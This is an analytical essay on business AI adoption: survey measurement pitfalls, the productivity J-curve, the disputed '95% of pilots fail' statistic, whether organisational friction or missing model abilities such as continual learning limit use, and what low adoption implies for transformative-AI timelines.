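Reorganisation can also lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five have built something valuable. The next year the five return to production, and the 100 workers make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, which overstates the real improvement of 10%. On a graph the dip and recovery form a J, so economists call this the productivity J-curve. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) applies the same reasoning to businesses that had to learn how to use computers.

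Executives' answers fit this pattern. Most of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on productivity, but on average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Optimistic executives would give the same answers at this stage about a tool that never delivers much. Even the expected gain is only about half a percent a year, roughly a tenth of the pace of productivity growth in 1920s manufacturing.

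The J-curve can hide large gains only if firms are investing heavily in reorganisation, and there is little sign that most are. Most adopters use AI in only a few business functions, and the typical paying firm on Ramp spends little on it. Ramp's figures leave out the time staff spend redesigning work, which could cost far more than the subscriptions. Still, the simpler explanation for flat productivity at most firms is that little has changed yet, and most of the investment in reorganisation may still be to come.

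### Does AI face the same delays?

AI avoids some of the obstacles that slowed the spread of electricity. In its September 2025 report on Claude use, Anthropic says adoption has been rapid partly because AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities got it. Subscriptions also let a firm start using AI without a large purchase and stop if the tool disappoints.

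These advantages speed up first use more than they speed up reorganisation. Factory owners could buy a motor long before it paid them to build a new factory. Similarly, an insurer can give employees a chatbot without changing its claims software, records, approval rules or division of work. But these should be quicker to replace than a building, and newer firms have less to replace. Yotzov and colleagues find higher AI use at younger firms, which can design their work around AI from the start, much as the new plants of the 1920s could adopt unit drive.

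AI may also help companies adopt it. An electric motor could not design a better factory, but a coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, convert old files, or test a new process. This could shorten the delay considerably where technical work is the obstacle, but it would help less where managers have to agree on who is responsible for mistakes or where staff resist the change.

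Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects AI to spread faster than electricity but thinks government and government-subsidised sectors will be slow to adopt it or use it well. Data on first use don't clearly fit this prediction. Health care and social assistance, a heavily regulated sector that depends on public money, has had an above-average adoption rate throughout the current BTOS series, although Kent Applied shows its lead shrinking from 2.9 points last winter to 1.8 points in the latest 12-week average. Cowen's argument is stronger for deeper use. For example, if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve the drugs.

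Physical work most resembles the old factories. A company can give thousands of office workers access to a better model overnight, but if it wants robots in a warehouse, it has to buy them, fit them into the building and decide what to do with equipment that still works. The long lags for solar power and electric cars show that physical technologies don't spread quickly just because they were invented recently. In office work, AI could therefore spread at the internet's pace, but it could take much longer where it depends on new machines.

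## How well have adoption figures predicted what came next?

Firms have predicted their own AI use six months ahead fairly well, but outside commentators have done worse. In the second half of 2025, several commentators took a dip in the BTOS and a misread percentage from another study as signs that businesses were losing interest in AI, but business use kept growing.

### The Apollo chart

In September 2025 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, charted BTOS results by firm size. In Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, he wrote that the data were "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies". According to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*, the adoption rate among firms with more than 250 employees had peaked just below 14% and fallen to 12% over the summer.

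Some readers drew sweeping conclusions from the chart. Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, shared it and commented that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered", according to ITPro. In November, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the same survey that the employment-weighted adoption rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy".

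Slok's chart plotted a six-survey moving average, which makes chance movements look smoother than they are. Each point on the line shares five of its six surveys with the point before, so one unusual survey affects the line for 12 weeks. For example, a single result for large firms that was six percentage points too low would lower the average by one percentage point for that whole period.

The survey also included few large firms. By Allen's breakdown for late 2025, firms with 250 or more employees supplied 2.2% of the roughly 20,000 replies per survey, more than twice their share of all firms. That is about 440 replies per survey, or about 2,600 over six surveys. If these were simple random samples, two six-survey averages with no surveys in common could differ by up to 1.8 points by chance (at 95% confidence), so the fall of nearly two points was at the edge of what chance would produce.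 Falls are also easy to find if one looks for them, because the chart has seven lines and a new point every two weeks.

The Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in producing goods or services that October, so nobody can check whether the decline continued. Willison updated the chart a year later and found that, under the broader question, the six-survey average for large firms had risen from about 30% early in 2026 to 40.7% in October. Large firms may have used AI a little less in production for a few months, but they were not giving it up.

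### Low rates as proof of slow diffusion

The old wording also misled people about the level of adoption. The St. Louis Fed says that in several early papers, researchers took the low BTOS rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and wondered why workers were adopting it faster than their employers. On 2 December 2025, Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* cited the BTOS rate of about 10% and called adoption "lower than you might expect". The Bureau had by then spent two weeks collecting answers to the broader question, which would give a first result of 17.3%, but it did not announce the change until the next day.

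The new wording weakened claims about the level of adoption more than claims about its pace, which was similar under both wordings, assuming adoption will eventually approach 100%.

### Firms' forecasts of their own use

The BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), Highfill and Samuels compared these expectations with actual use six months later. They found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations.

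The table combines figures from their paper, as TechInformed reports them, with others from Allen, ITPro and the Census Bureau.

| When firms answered | Expected use within six months | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Growth of over a quarter | Growth of 14% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% (end of June 2025) |
| Late summer 2025 | 13.7% | Unknown, because the wording changed |
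| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% | Just over 21% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Spring 2026 | 23% at most | 24% to 25% (October 2026) |

The error in 2023 was large as a percentage, but only about 4% of firms used AI then, so the gap between expected and actual use was around half a percentage point. The 2025 forecast looks slightly less accurate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which covers November 2025 to January 2026 and puts expected use at 22%. By autumn 2026, more firms were using AI than had expected to in the spring.

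The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that predictions differed from actual use by less than two percentage points on average, with large differences between industries. Nationally, a forecaster who always predicted no change would have done about as well, because the rate rose by only about 1.5 points every six months under the old wording.

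Predicting a change in the pace of adoption is harder. Goldschlag finds one case in which businesses' expectations did so. Expected use began to climb faster in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until early 2025. But the Census Bureau introduced a new sample of businesses that same August, which alone could have raised expectations. Poleg estimates that actual use also began to accelerate in late August 2024, in which case expectations did not signal the change in advance.

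The Richmond Fed tested a longer forecast in its survey of businesses in the mid-Atlantic states and the Carolinas. Kosakow and Waddell (2026), in *Firms and Artificial Intelligence*, report that in June 2024, 16% of firms had automated tasks with AI in the previous two years and 45% expected to do so by 2026. In December 2025, 56% said they used AI in their operations. Kosakow and Waddell conclude that adoption exceeded expectations, but also describe the two as "generally aligned".

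How well firms predicted their AI use depends on the comparison. Using AI in operations is broader than automating tasks with it, and only about 40% of firms in December said they used AI to automate repetitive tasks, slightly fewer than the 45% who had expected to automate. The earlier survey also defined AI explicitly, and the mix of firms had changed. The result supports only the modest conclusion that firms correctly expected AI use to more than double in 18 months.

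Firms seem to be worse at predicting what AI will do for them. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew faster where more adopters had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. But labour's contribution to output growth showed no statistically significant relative decline where more had wanted to automate labour. The data cover whole industries, so they could hide effects at the few firms that used AI. Still, executives' forecasts of productivity gains deserve less trust than their forecasts of use.

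### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The most widely quoted adoption statistic of 2025 came from NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops protocols for AI agents to work together. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) stated that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" from generative AI. The paper's figures on how far organisations had adopted it show something different.

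| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row, including the 80% that never piloted a custom tool. Wiblin (2026) points out that a quarter of those that did run a pilot succeeded. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, the proportion was four in five.

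Challapally and colleagues also defined success strictly. A custom tool counted as successful only if users or executives remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Elsewhere they define success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable results, and say they measured returns six months after the pilot. A tool that broke even, or took a year to pay off, could count as a failure. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who objected that "unsuccessful" by this definition does not mean zero returns. Challapally and colleagues warn that six months may be too short and understate success.

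The sample was small. The research drew on interviews with 52 organisations, 153 survey responses collected at four industry conferences, and a review of over 300 publicly announced AI projects. The percentages in the table seem to come from the interviews, in which case 5% means two or three organisations. If three of the 52 succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's figure of a quarter is no more reliable, because it would rest on about ten organisations that ran pilots. If three of those ten succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

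Another result in the same document conflicts with the headline. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%, which would mean that at least a third of pilots reached deployment. But a later table gives almost the same numbers as shares of all deployments, so it is unclear what they measure.

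The claim spread despite these problems. Fortune (2025) reported it on 18 August as a finding about pilots, and gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, repeated those numbers and linked that week's fall in technology shares to the claim and to remarks by OpenAI's Sam Altman about a bubble in AI start-ups. Few people could check the claim, because readers had to fill in a form to request the document. Kahn also noted that NANDA might benefit if people believed that current AI tools fail and agents would do better, but saw no sign that it had skewed the results.

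Later evidence supports a weaker claim. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues a few months afterwards, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity, so large measurable gains were uncommon. But TechInformed describes a March 2026 Atlanta Fed working paper that found productivity gains varying by sector, and in McKinsey's mid-2026 survey 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on earnings. None of these studies follows individual pilots, so they cannot be used to calculate a better failure rate, but they make it very unlikely that 95% of organisations get nothing from AI.

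### Do adoption figures predict what AI will be able to do?

Highfill and Samuels compare firms' expectations with later use of AI and with industry outcomes, but not with the abilities of later models. There is little reason to think adoption data would predict those abilities. A restaurant owner filling in the BTOS knows whether the business plans to use AI, but has no special knowledge of what AI laboratories are about to release.

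In the summer and early autumn of 2025, reported AI use at the largest firms was falling. In November, according to Willison, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached an "inflection point" at which they could solve many much harder coding problems. Someone who had taken the dip as a sign that AI progress was stalling would have been wrong within about two months.

Adoption and ability have also grown at different rates. The BTOS rate rose by 44% in the year to November 2026, from 17.3% to 25.0%. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, it grows about tenfold in a year. Adoption hardly moved in the year before August 2024, so no simple rule for converting one growth rate into the other would have worked in both years.

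If AI ability and adoption are linked, ability more likely drives adoption than the reverse. Growth in the BTOS rate sped up in each 12-week round after the November 2025 models appeared. But that is one episode, and firms may simply have been copying their competitors.

### How to read a new adoption figure

Suppose the next BTOS result is 24%, down from 25%. Three checks would show whether the fall means anything.

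The Bureau may have changed the question's wording, its examples or the period it covers. For a percentage like NANDA's, the group it describes also needs checking, because 5% of all organisations is a very different result from 5% of pilots.

Chance alone can move the national BTOS rate by about 0.9 points between two surveys, and the rate can move more if one panel contains fewer AI users than another. It is better to compare a panel's answers with its own from 12 weeks earlier. Small surveys need even more caution. Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) found that two-thirds of Texas firms used AI in May 2026, unchanged from December. With 313 replies, its margin of error is about five points, so it could have missed a real increase about as large as the one the BTOS recorded over a whole year.

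An adoption rate can rise quickly while most users do little with AI. In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey, 61% of service firms used AI. But Liberty Street Economics reports that three-quarters of service firms described their investment in it as minimal to modest, and only 15% had committed significant resources. For a forecaster estimating how much work AI is doing, a rise in that 15% would matter more than a rise in the 61%.

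## Is adoption held back by organisations or by what AI still cannot do?

Three-quarters of the service firms in the New York Fed's survey have invested little in AI. They may be slow to adopt a tool that would repay a bigger investment, or they may have judged correctly that today's AI can't do much more for them. Low adoption is a sign that AI itself has far to go only if the second explanation is largely right.

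### The case that organisations are slow

A company can buy AI for its employees in a day, but changing how the company works takes much longer. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner where human-resources executives discussed whether individual employees' use of AI can lead to gains for a whole organisation. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had achieved. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows.

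AI can save workers time without speeding up a company much, partly because it may shorten only one step in a longer process. Suppose a supplier contract takes ten working days from request to signature, and a lawyer spends one of those days drafting it. If AI halves the drafting time, the company signs the contract 5% sooner. Even instant drafting would save only 10%, because the other nine days go on approvals, negotiation and waiting. The lawyer could truthfully report a large gain while the company signed its contracts almost no faster.

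Fear of liability can stop a project. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". A bank, for example, may worry about having to pay if an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Companies also need staff who know how to use AI, records it can read and, in some industries, a regulator's approval. Employees have to change their habits, and may resist AI to protect their jobs.

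Some of those who blame organisations for slow AI adoption benefit from that explanation. AlixPartners sells advice on reorganising companies. In its filing to go public, Anthropic lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth, which is a more comfortable explanation for an AI company than a weakness in its models. Still, organisations can be slow to adopt technology that works, as when factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

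### The case that models lack essential abilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a prominent defender of the opposite view. In his June essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) rejected the explanation that large companies had not transformed their work because their managers were "too stodgy". He had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his own podcast, where there was no corporate bureaucracy to hold him back. He rated the models five out of ten at short, self-contained language tasks such as tidying up transcripts and finding good clips.

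Patel thought AI lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience on the job. A human editor notices what the audience likes and remembers it. A model may adapt within a session, but it loses most of what it learned when the session ends, so users can only write better instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025.

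In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thought that AI models lacked abilities needed for broad economic value. Some people said that AI wasn't in wider use outside coding because every technology takes time to spread. He called this "cope" and thought they were glossing over the missing abilities.

Patel's evidence includes how AI companies train their models. They buy practice environments in which a model learns tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. A model that could learn on the job wouldn't need to practise each program in advance. Patel accepts that it is efficient to teach common skills once and copy them to every user, but many skills are specific to a single workplace. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but it would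 not be worth training one for each laboratory's method of preparing slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task.

Patel also argued from revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thought companies would spend trillions on AI that could match them. He estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. This is weaker evidence, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI would buy little of it even if it could match their workers. Competition between AI companies could also keep revenue low by pushing prices far below the wages of the people whose work AI does.

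### Would capable AI fit in like a skilled immigrant?

To support his view, Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join the economy immediately, and answers that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do the same things. Nobody redesigns a company before these immigrants arrive. The immigrants find out what an employer or customer needs, learn the local customs and ask for help when they get stuck.

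The argument has five steps:

1. An AI with all the abilities of a skilled office worker could fit into a company at least as easily as a new employee.
2. Companies take on new employees all the time.
3. Such an AI would therefore spread quickly.
4. AI has not spread quickly into most kinds of work.
5. Today's AI must therefore lack some of those abilities.

Patel thinks AI would have an easier start at a company than a person, because it could read all of the company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and bad hires are costly. A company that had found one good AI worker could start another copy of it.

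The first step is open to challenge, because hiring depends on routines that employers and courts have developed over generations. Employers can check references and qualifications, try someone out for a few months, and dismiss them if things go badly. Courts can hold a person responsible for fraud or negligence. An AI has no references and no career to lose, and it may be unclear who has to pay for its mistakes. Copies of an AI also share weaknesses, so thousands of them could misread the same tax rule on the same day, while an accountant who misreads it harms a few clients. A careful company might therefore test an AI for longer than it would test a person of equal ability.

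Immigrants can face formal barriers too. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for a licence to operate, despite being as skilled as before. Similarly, an AI with full human ability might not enter such occupations quickly. Most jobs need no licence, though, and companies could develop routines for testing and insuring AI workers. Such barriers make long delays plausible in medicine or banking, but they don't explain why a marketing agency would hesitate for long over an AI that matched its staff at a fraction of their pay.

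Even if all five steps are right, they show only that today's AI is not equivalent to a skilled employee. Companies might still be underusing the abilities it does have. For example, AI might be able to help with 30% of a company's work while the company uses it for only 5%.

Patel still holds his view of continual learning. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he repeated the saxophone comparison and wrote that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to rely on written notes from one session to the next.

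AI developers disagree about how long this will last. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In June 2025, Patel estimated an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His August 2026 essay still treats continual learning as a future development.

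### What each explanation predicts

Adoption figures show only the combined effect of the models' abilities and people's willingness to use them:

share of work done with AI = share AI can usefully help with × share of that for which people use it.

American workers used generative AI during about 6% of their hours in spring 2026. That figure could result if AI could help with 60% of their work and they used it for a tenth of that, or if it could help with only 12% and they used it for half. Distinguishing between these cases requires other evidence.

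| Evidence | If organisations are the main limit | If missing abilities are the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for not using AI | Skills, cost, legal worries, resistance | Unreliable results, or no useful application |
| People doing the same task | Use varies with employer and habit | Use is similar |
| Encouragement by managers | Raises use considerably | Makes little lasting difference |
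| Release of a better model | Use grows gradually | Use jumps once AI is good enough |
| Reorganising work | Brings much larger gains from the same model | Brings small gains until models improve |

### The reasons businesses give

British firms mostly report organisational obstacles. Earlier ONS research found that the most common were difficulty identifying uses for AI, cost and a lack of expertise. In June 2026, about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees said a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed adoption, and 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size, said cost had. Fewer named regulation, employees' concerns or the availability of products. Among firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no obstacle in the previous three months.

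Regulation may matter more than this suggests, because the survey leaves out finance and publicly provided health care. The importance of skills is also uncertain. Nasstar's *The AI skills gap uncovered*, a page from a technology company, reports results from the first round of the British government's survey, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*. Six in ten businesses named a lack of AI skills as a barrier, more than named cost, unclear regulation or ethical concerns. That is more than three times the ONS figure for mid-sized firms a year later. Skills are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so the answers probably depend heavily on how surveys ask the question.

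Even a clear survey answer may fit both explanations. A roofing company that can't identify a use for AI may not have looked very hard, or AI may have little to offer it. Fewer British businesses consider AI irrelevant than a year earlier, which could mean that AI became more useful to them or that their managers learned more about it.

A lack of expertise is just as hard to classify. Companies don't need accounting expertise to benefit from a new accountant, because the accountant brings it. If companies need special training to benefit from AI, this is partly because AI can't yet work out for itself how to be useful to them, as Byrnes argued.

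People who already use AI know more about its faults. Anthropic (2025) tested a new interviewing tool on 1,250 professionals, including scientists. HackerNoon reports that concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews with scientists. One information-security researcher said that having to check every detail of an agent's work defeated the purpose of using it.

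These interviews took place before the 2026 models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake (0.99²⁰). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 98%. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore turn a tool that needs constant checking into one that a company can let run unsupervised, and cause the jump in use that the second explanation predicts.

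### Different use of the same models

Any firm can buy roughly the same AI models, so the models' abilities alone can't explain why similar firms use them so differently. Among workers in the RPS, whether someone uses AI for a task depends much more on the person than on the task. If the models' abilities were the only limit, people doing the same task should use AI about equally.

Patel could reply that workers whose tasks the survey treats as identical are doing different work. Two biologists who both "examine slides", for example, might work with very different slides. But experience with AI on one task also seems to make people more likely to use it for others, which suggests that habit and skill account for some of the difference in AI use.

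Management seems to matter as well. American and European workers use AI more where their employers encourage it, and ONS finds that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI and other advanced technologies. This link probably does not arise only because managers promote AI where it works best, since well-run firms also adopt other technologies sooner. But good managers may run the kinds of business with the most use for new technology.

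Small firms, which have fewer layers of approval, appear to use AI more intensively once they adopt it. In new ONS questions from June 2026, 17% of adopters with fewer than ten employees said they used AI extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. This fits the explanation that organisations hold adoption back, though a three-person business could call its use extensive with far less AI. Large firms were also much more likely to be unsure how much they used it.

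AI use is low in some clerical jobs, such as reception work, even though researchers rated AI as able to help with many clerical tasks. Organisations could be holding adoption back, but the ratings may instead be too optimistic about these jobs. Researchers usually rate tasks from written descriptions, and a description such as "schedule appointments" leaves out that the receptionist also has to calm an anxious patient and remember which doctor always runs late.

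Differences between users can show that organisations and habits matter, but not how much more work AI could do without those obstacles. Suppose the average worker uses AI for 10% of their work, and the keenest people in the same job use it for 30%. Organisations and habits could explain the gap between 10% and 30%. The other 70% could be work that AI cannot do, or work where everyone faces the same obstacles to using it, such as the law.

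### What happened when models improved

A new model reaches every customer at about the same time, so releases are a useful test of how much adoption depends on what AI can do. The BTOS adoption rate grew faster after the coding models of November 2025, but it did not jump. The survey could not show whether existing users began to do much more with AI.

The change was larger among the people most likely to benefit. In the RPS, the share of hours that computer and mathematical workers spent using generative AI rose by more than half between late 2025 and spring 2026, although the number of respondents is small. Their employers are unlikely to have reorganised that fast, so better models are the more likely explanation.

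Across all occupations, however, the time saved per hour of AI use stayed flat while the models improved, and the survey can't show why. Someone who blames organisations would say that the work around the tool had not changed, while Patel could say that the models had improved at everything except learning on the job.

### Interviews at companies that use Claude

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by its researchers Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, draws on 66 anonymous interviews with executives, department heads and other employees at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose the companies for variety and not to represent the economy, and included AI start-ups, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and century-old businesses.

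Anthropic interviewed customers about its own product, and most of the evidence of benefits is self-reported. The sample excludes companies that never bought Claude, so the interviews are better evidence about what limits gains after adoption than about why firms don't adopt.

Some projects failed even though the software worked. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes a law firm where a senior developer took less than a week to build an agent that checked for conflicts of interest. Lawyers could request a check in ordinary language, but the new process passed complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who ran the checks. The staff objected, and the firm went back to its old procedure.

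Another company used AI to compare applications with its policies before a person reviewed them. It wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases, and planned to add over 90% fewer reviewers the following year than it had intended. Reviewers resisted, and the company considered offering them gift vouchers as motivation. This was partly an organisational failure, but the company needed the reviewers' cooperation only because it was not ready to let AI decide alone.

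An accountant used AI to write a program that checked whether employers' pension contributions had reached the right investment funds. Doing this by hand meant comparing records from dozens of systems and providers, and took up to 80 hours. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the company needed an outside supplier to build a proper version, and months later nobody was using it.

Employees may also have little reason to spread a useful method or to reveal the time it saves, which makes it hard for a company to reorganise around the savings. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article on the same study, reports that among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. One executive found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week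 walking their dogs.

Other problems came from the AI's output. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. An experienced colleague might have known they were out of date, so the error looks like a result of the missing workplace knowledge that Patel describes. But someone could also have prevented the problem by giving the AI the right assumptions or checking its work sooner.

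Anthropic says the most valuable uses often involved reorganising work. Faisal describes two patterns. Some companies broadened jobs so that one person could handle a whole process. Others moved people to tasks that models could not do and that now delayed the rest of the work, such as reviewing code, making judgements about sales or setting strategy.

This supports the organisational explanation, since these companies got more from the same models by changing how people worked. But the second pattern also depends on AI's limits, because companies would have less reason to move people into reviewing code and choosing strategy if models had good enough judgement to do that work. Organisations are slow partly because they have to design work around a tool that does some parts of a job very well and others badly.

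### Why coding may be different

In software, writing the code is often no longer the slowest step. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, an account from the team that makes Claude Code, says that writing code and tests now rarely slows the team down, and that checking, code review and security have become the bottlenecks. An adviser on workplace change similarly told Peck that AI has sped up coding but not the process of deciding what to do with the code.

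Anthropic is an extreme example of a company that has reorganised around AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. Anthropic was studying itself, and it has unusual staff and early access to its own models, but its experience shows how much more AI an organisation can use if it adapts its work to AI.

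Programming suits AI's current abilities and also presents fewer organisational obstacles. Software tests can catch many mistakes automatically, so imperfect reliability is easier to tolerate. Much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down in the code, so it matters less that a model forgets earlier sessions. Patel himself thinks written summaries of past work will be less brittle in software than elsewhere because software is so text-based. Programmers can also connect AI to their own tools without waiting for another department. Rapid adoption in coding therefore shows that AI can spread fast when it is capable and easy to integrate, but it doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

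Elsewhere, organisations and the limits of AI probably each explain part of the shortfall. Uneven use among people doing the same work, and the projects that Anthropic's customers abandoned, are good evidence that companies could get considerably more from existing models, but much weaker evidence that those models could do most jobs. Nurses and sales managers rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and no automatic test can immediately show whether they made the right decision. In jobs like these, reorganisation might double or triple AI use and still leave most of the work to people until models become more reliable and learn from experience.

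## Does slow adoption mean transformative AI is further off, or only that its effects come later?

AI affects the economy only after it has both gained the necessary abilities and had time to spread. If organisations are holding adoption back, AI could become able to transform the economy just as soon, but the transformation would come later.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do most paid work in 2034 and expects the effects ten years later, in 2044. If new research shows that companies take 15 years to absorb such a technology, the forecaster should move the effects to 2049. The 2034 date should change only if slow adoption is also evidence about what AI can't do.

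### What low adoption implies about ability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how large that change should be. The numbers in this example, including those that follow, are invented. Suppose a forecaster defines transformative AI by its abilities and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, AI already has nearly all the abilities it needs, and transformative AI is four years away. Under the second, it lacks important abilities, and transformative AI is 15 years away. The average wait is 9.5 years.

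The forecaster then learns that adoption is low. This is what one would expect if AI lacked important abilities, so it has a probability of 0.9 under that hypothesis. But companies might also be slow to adopt an AI that was nearly sufficient, so low adoption still has a probability of 0.6 under the other one. The revised probability that AI lacks important abilities is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

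Under these assumptions, the average wait becomes 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 15 = 10.6 years, 1.1 years longer than before.

| Probability of low adoption if AI is nearly sufficient | Probability of low adoption if AI lacks abilities | Revised chance that AI lacks abilities | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 9.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% | 10.6 years |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 75% | 12.3 years |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 13.9 years |

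The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Someone who thinks organisations take decades to absorb any technology would choose numbers close to the top row, and should learn almost nothing about AI's abilities from low adoption. Patel, who thinks an AI with the abilities of a skilled immigrant would spread quickly, would choose numbers closer to the bottom row. So two people can accept the same adoption rate and disagree about whether it is evidence about timelines.

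Low adoption usually shifts the expected date of the economic change more than the expected date of transformative AI. If the forecaster also raises the expected lag from 8 years to 12, the average wait for the economic effect rises from 17.5 years to 22.6. Only 1.1 of those 5.1 extra years come from doubts about AI's ability, and the rest come from the longer lag.

A second report of low adoption adds much less evidence than the first, because a firm survey and a worker survey mostly measure the same slow process. A forecaster who repeated the calculation as if the second report were independent and equally strong would wrongly raise the wait to 11.6 years. Adoption data also add less when there are direct tests of AI. A forecaster who already knows how long a task models can finish should revise only for abilities that the tests leave out, such as learning on the job.

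### Slow effects despite rapid progress

The best-known argument for a long lag is the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's transformative economic and social effects would arrive "on the timescale of decades". They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that each of the four stages, from capabilities to adaptation, has its own speed limit. *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay by Second Thoughts, quotes its example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test each new product slowly, however well it performs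 in the laboratory.

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this reaction strange in a guide to their argument that September, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Their forecast is mainly about the lag between capabilities and effects, and people who cite it as a prediction that AI progress will stall have misread it.

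They do make some claims about ability, including that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also think slow adoption can slow the technology itself, because AI often has to learn from real use. If so, the two parts of the sum are not independent. Suppose AI needs five rounds of learning from customers before it can do a job. If cautious customers stretch each round from one year to two, AI will gain the ability in ten years instead of five.

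In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks Narayanan whether AI could instead learn from games, code and simulated workplaces, and then apply those skills elsewhere. Narayanan agrees that this would count strongly against the speed limit. He would also find it very convincing if a small team could build an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, but he had seen no sign that extra computing power alone could achieve this. Slow adoption is therefore evidence for later transformative capabilities only to the extent that developers can't find substitutes for real customers.

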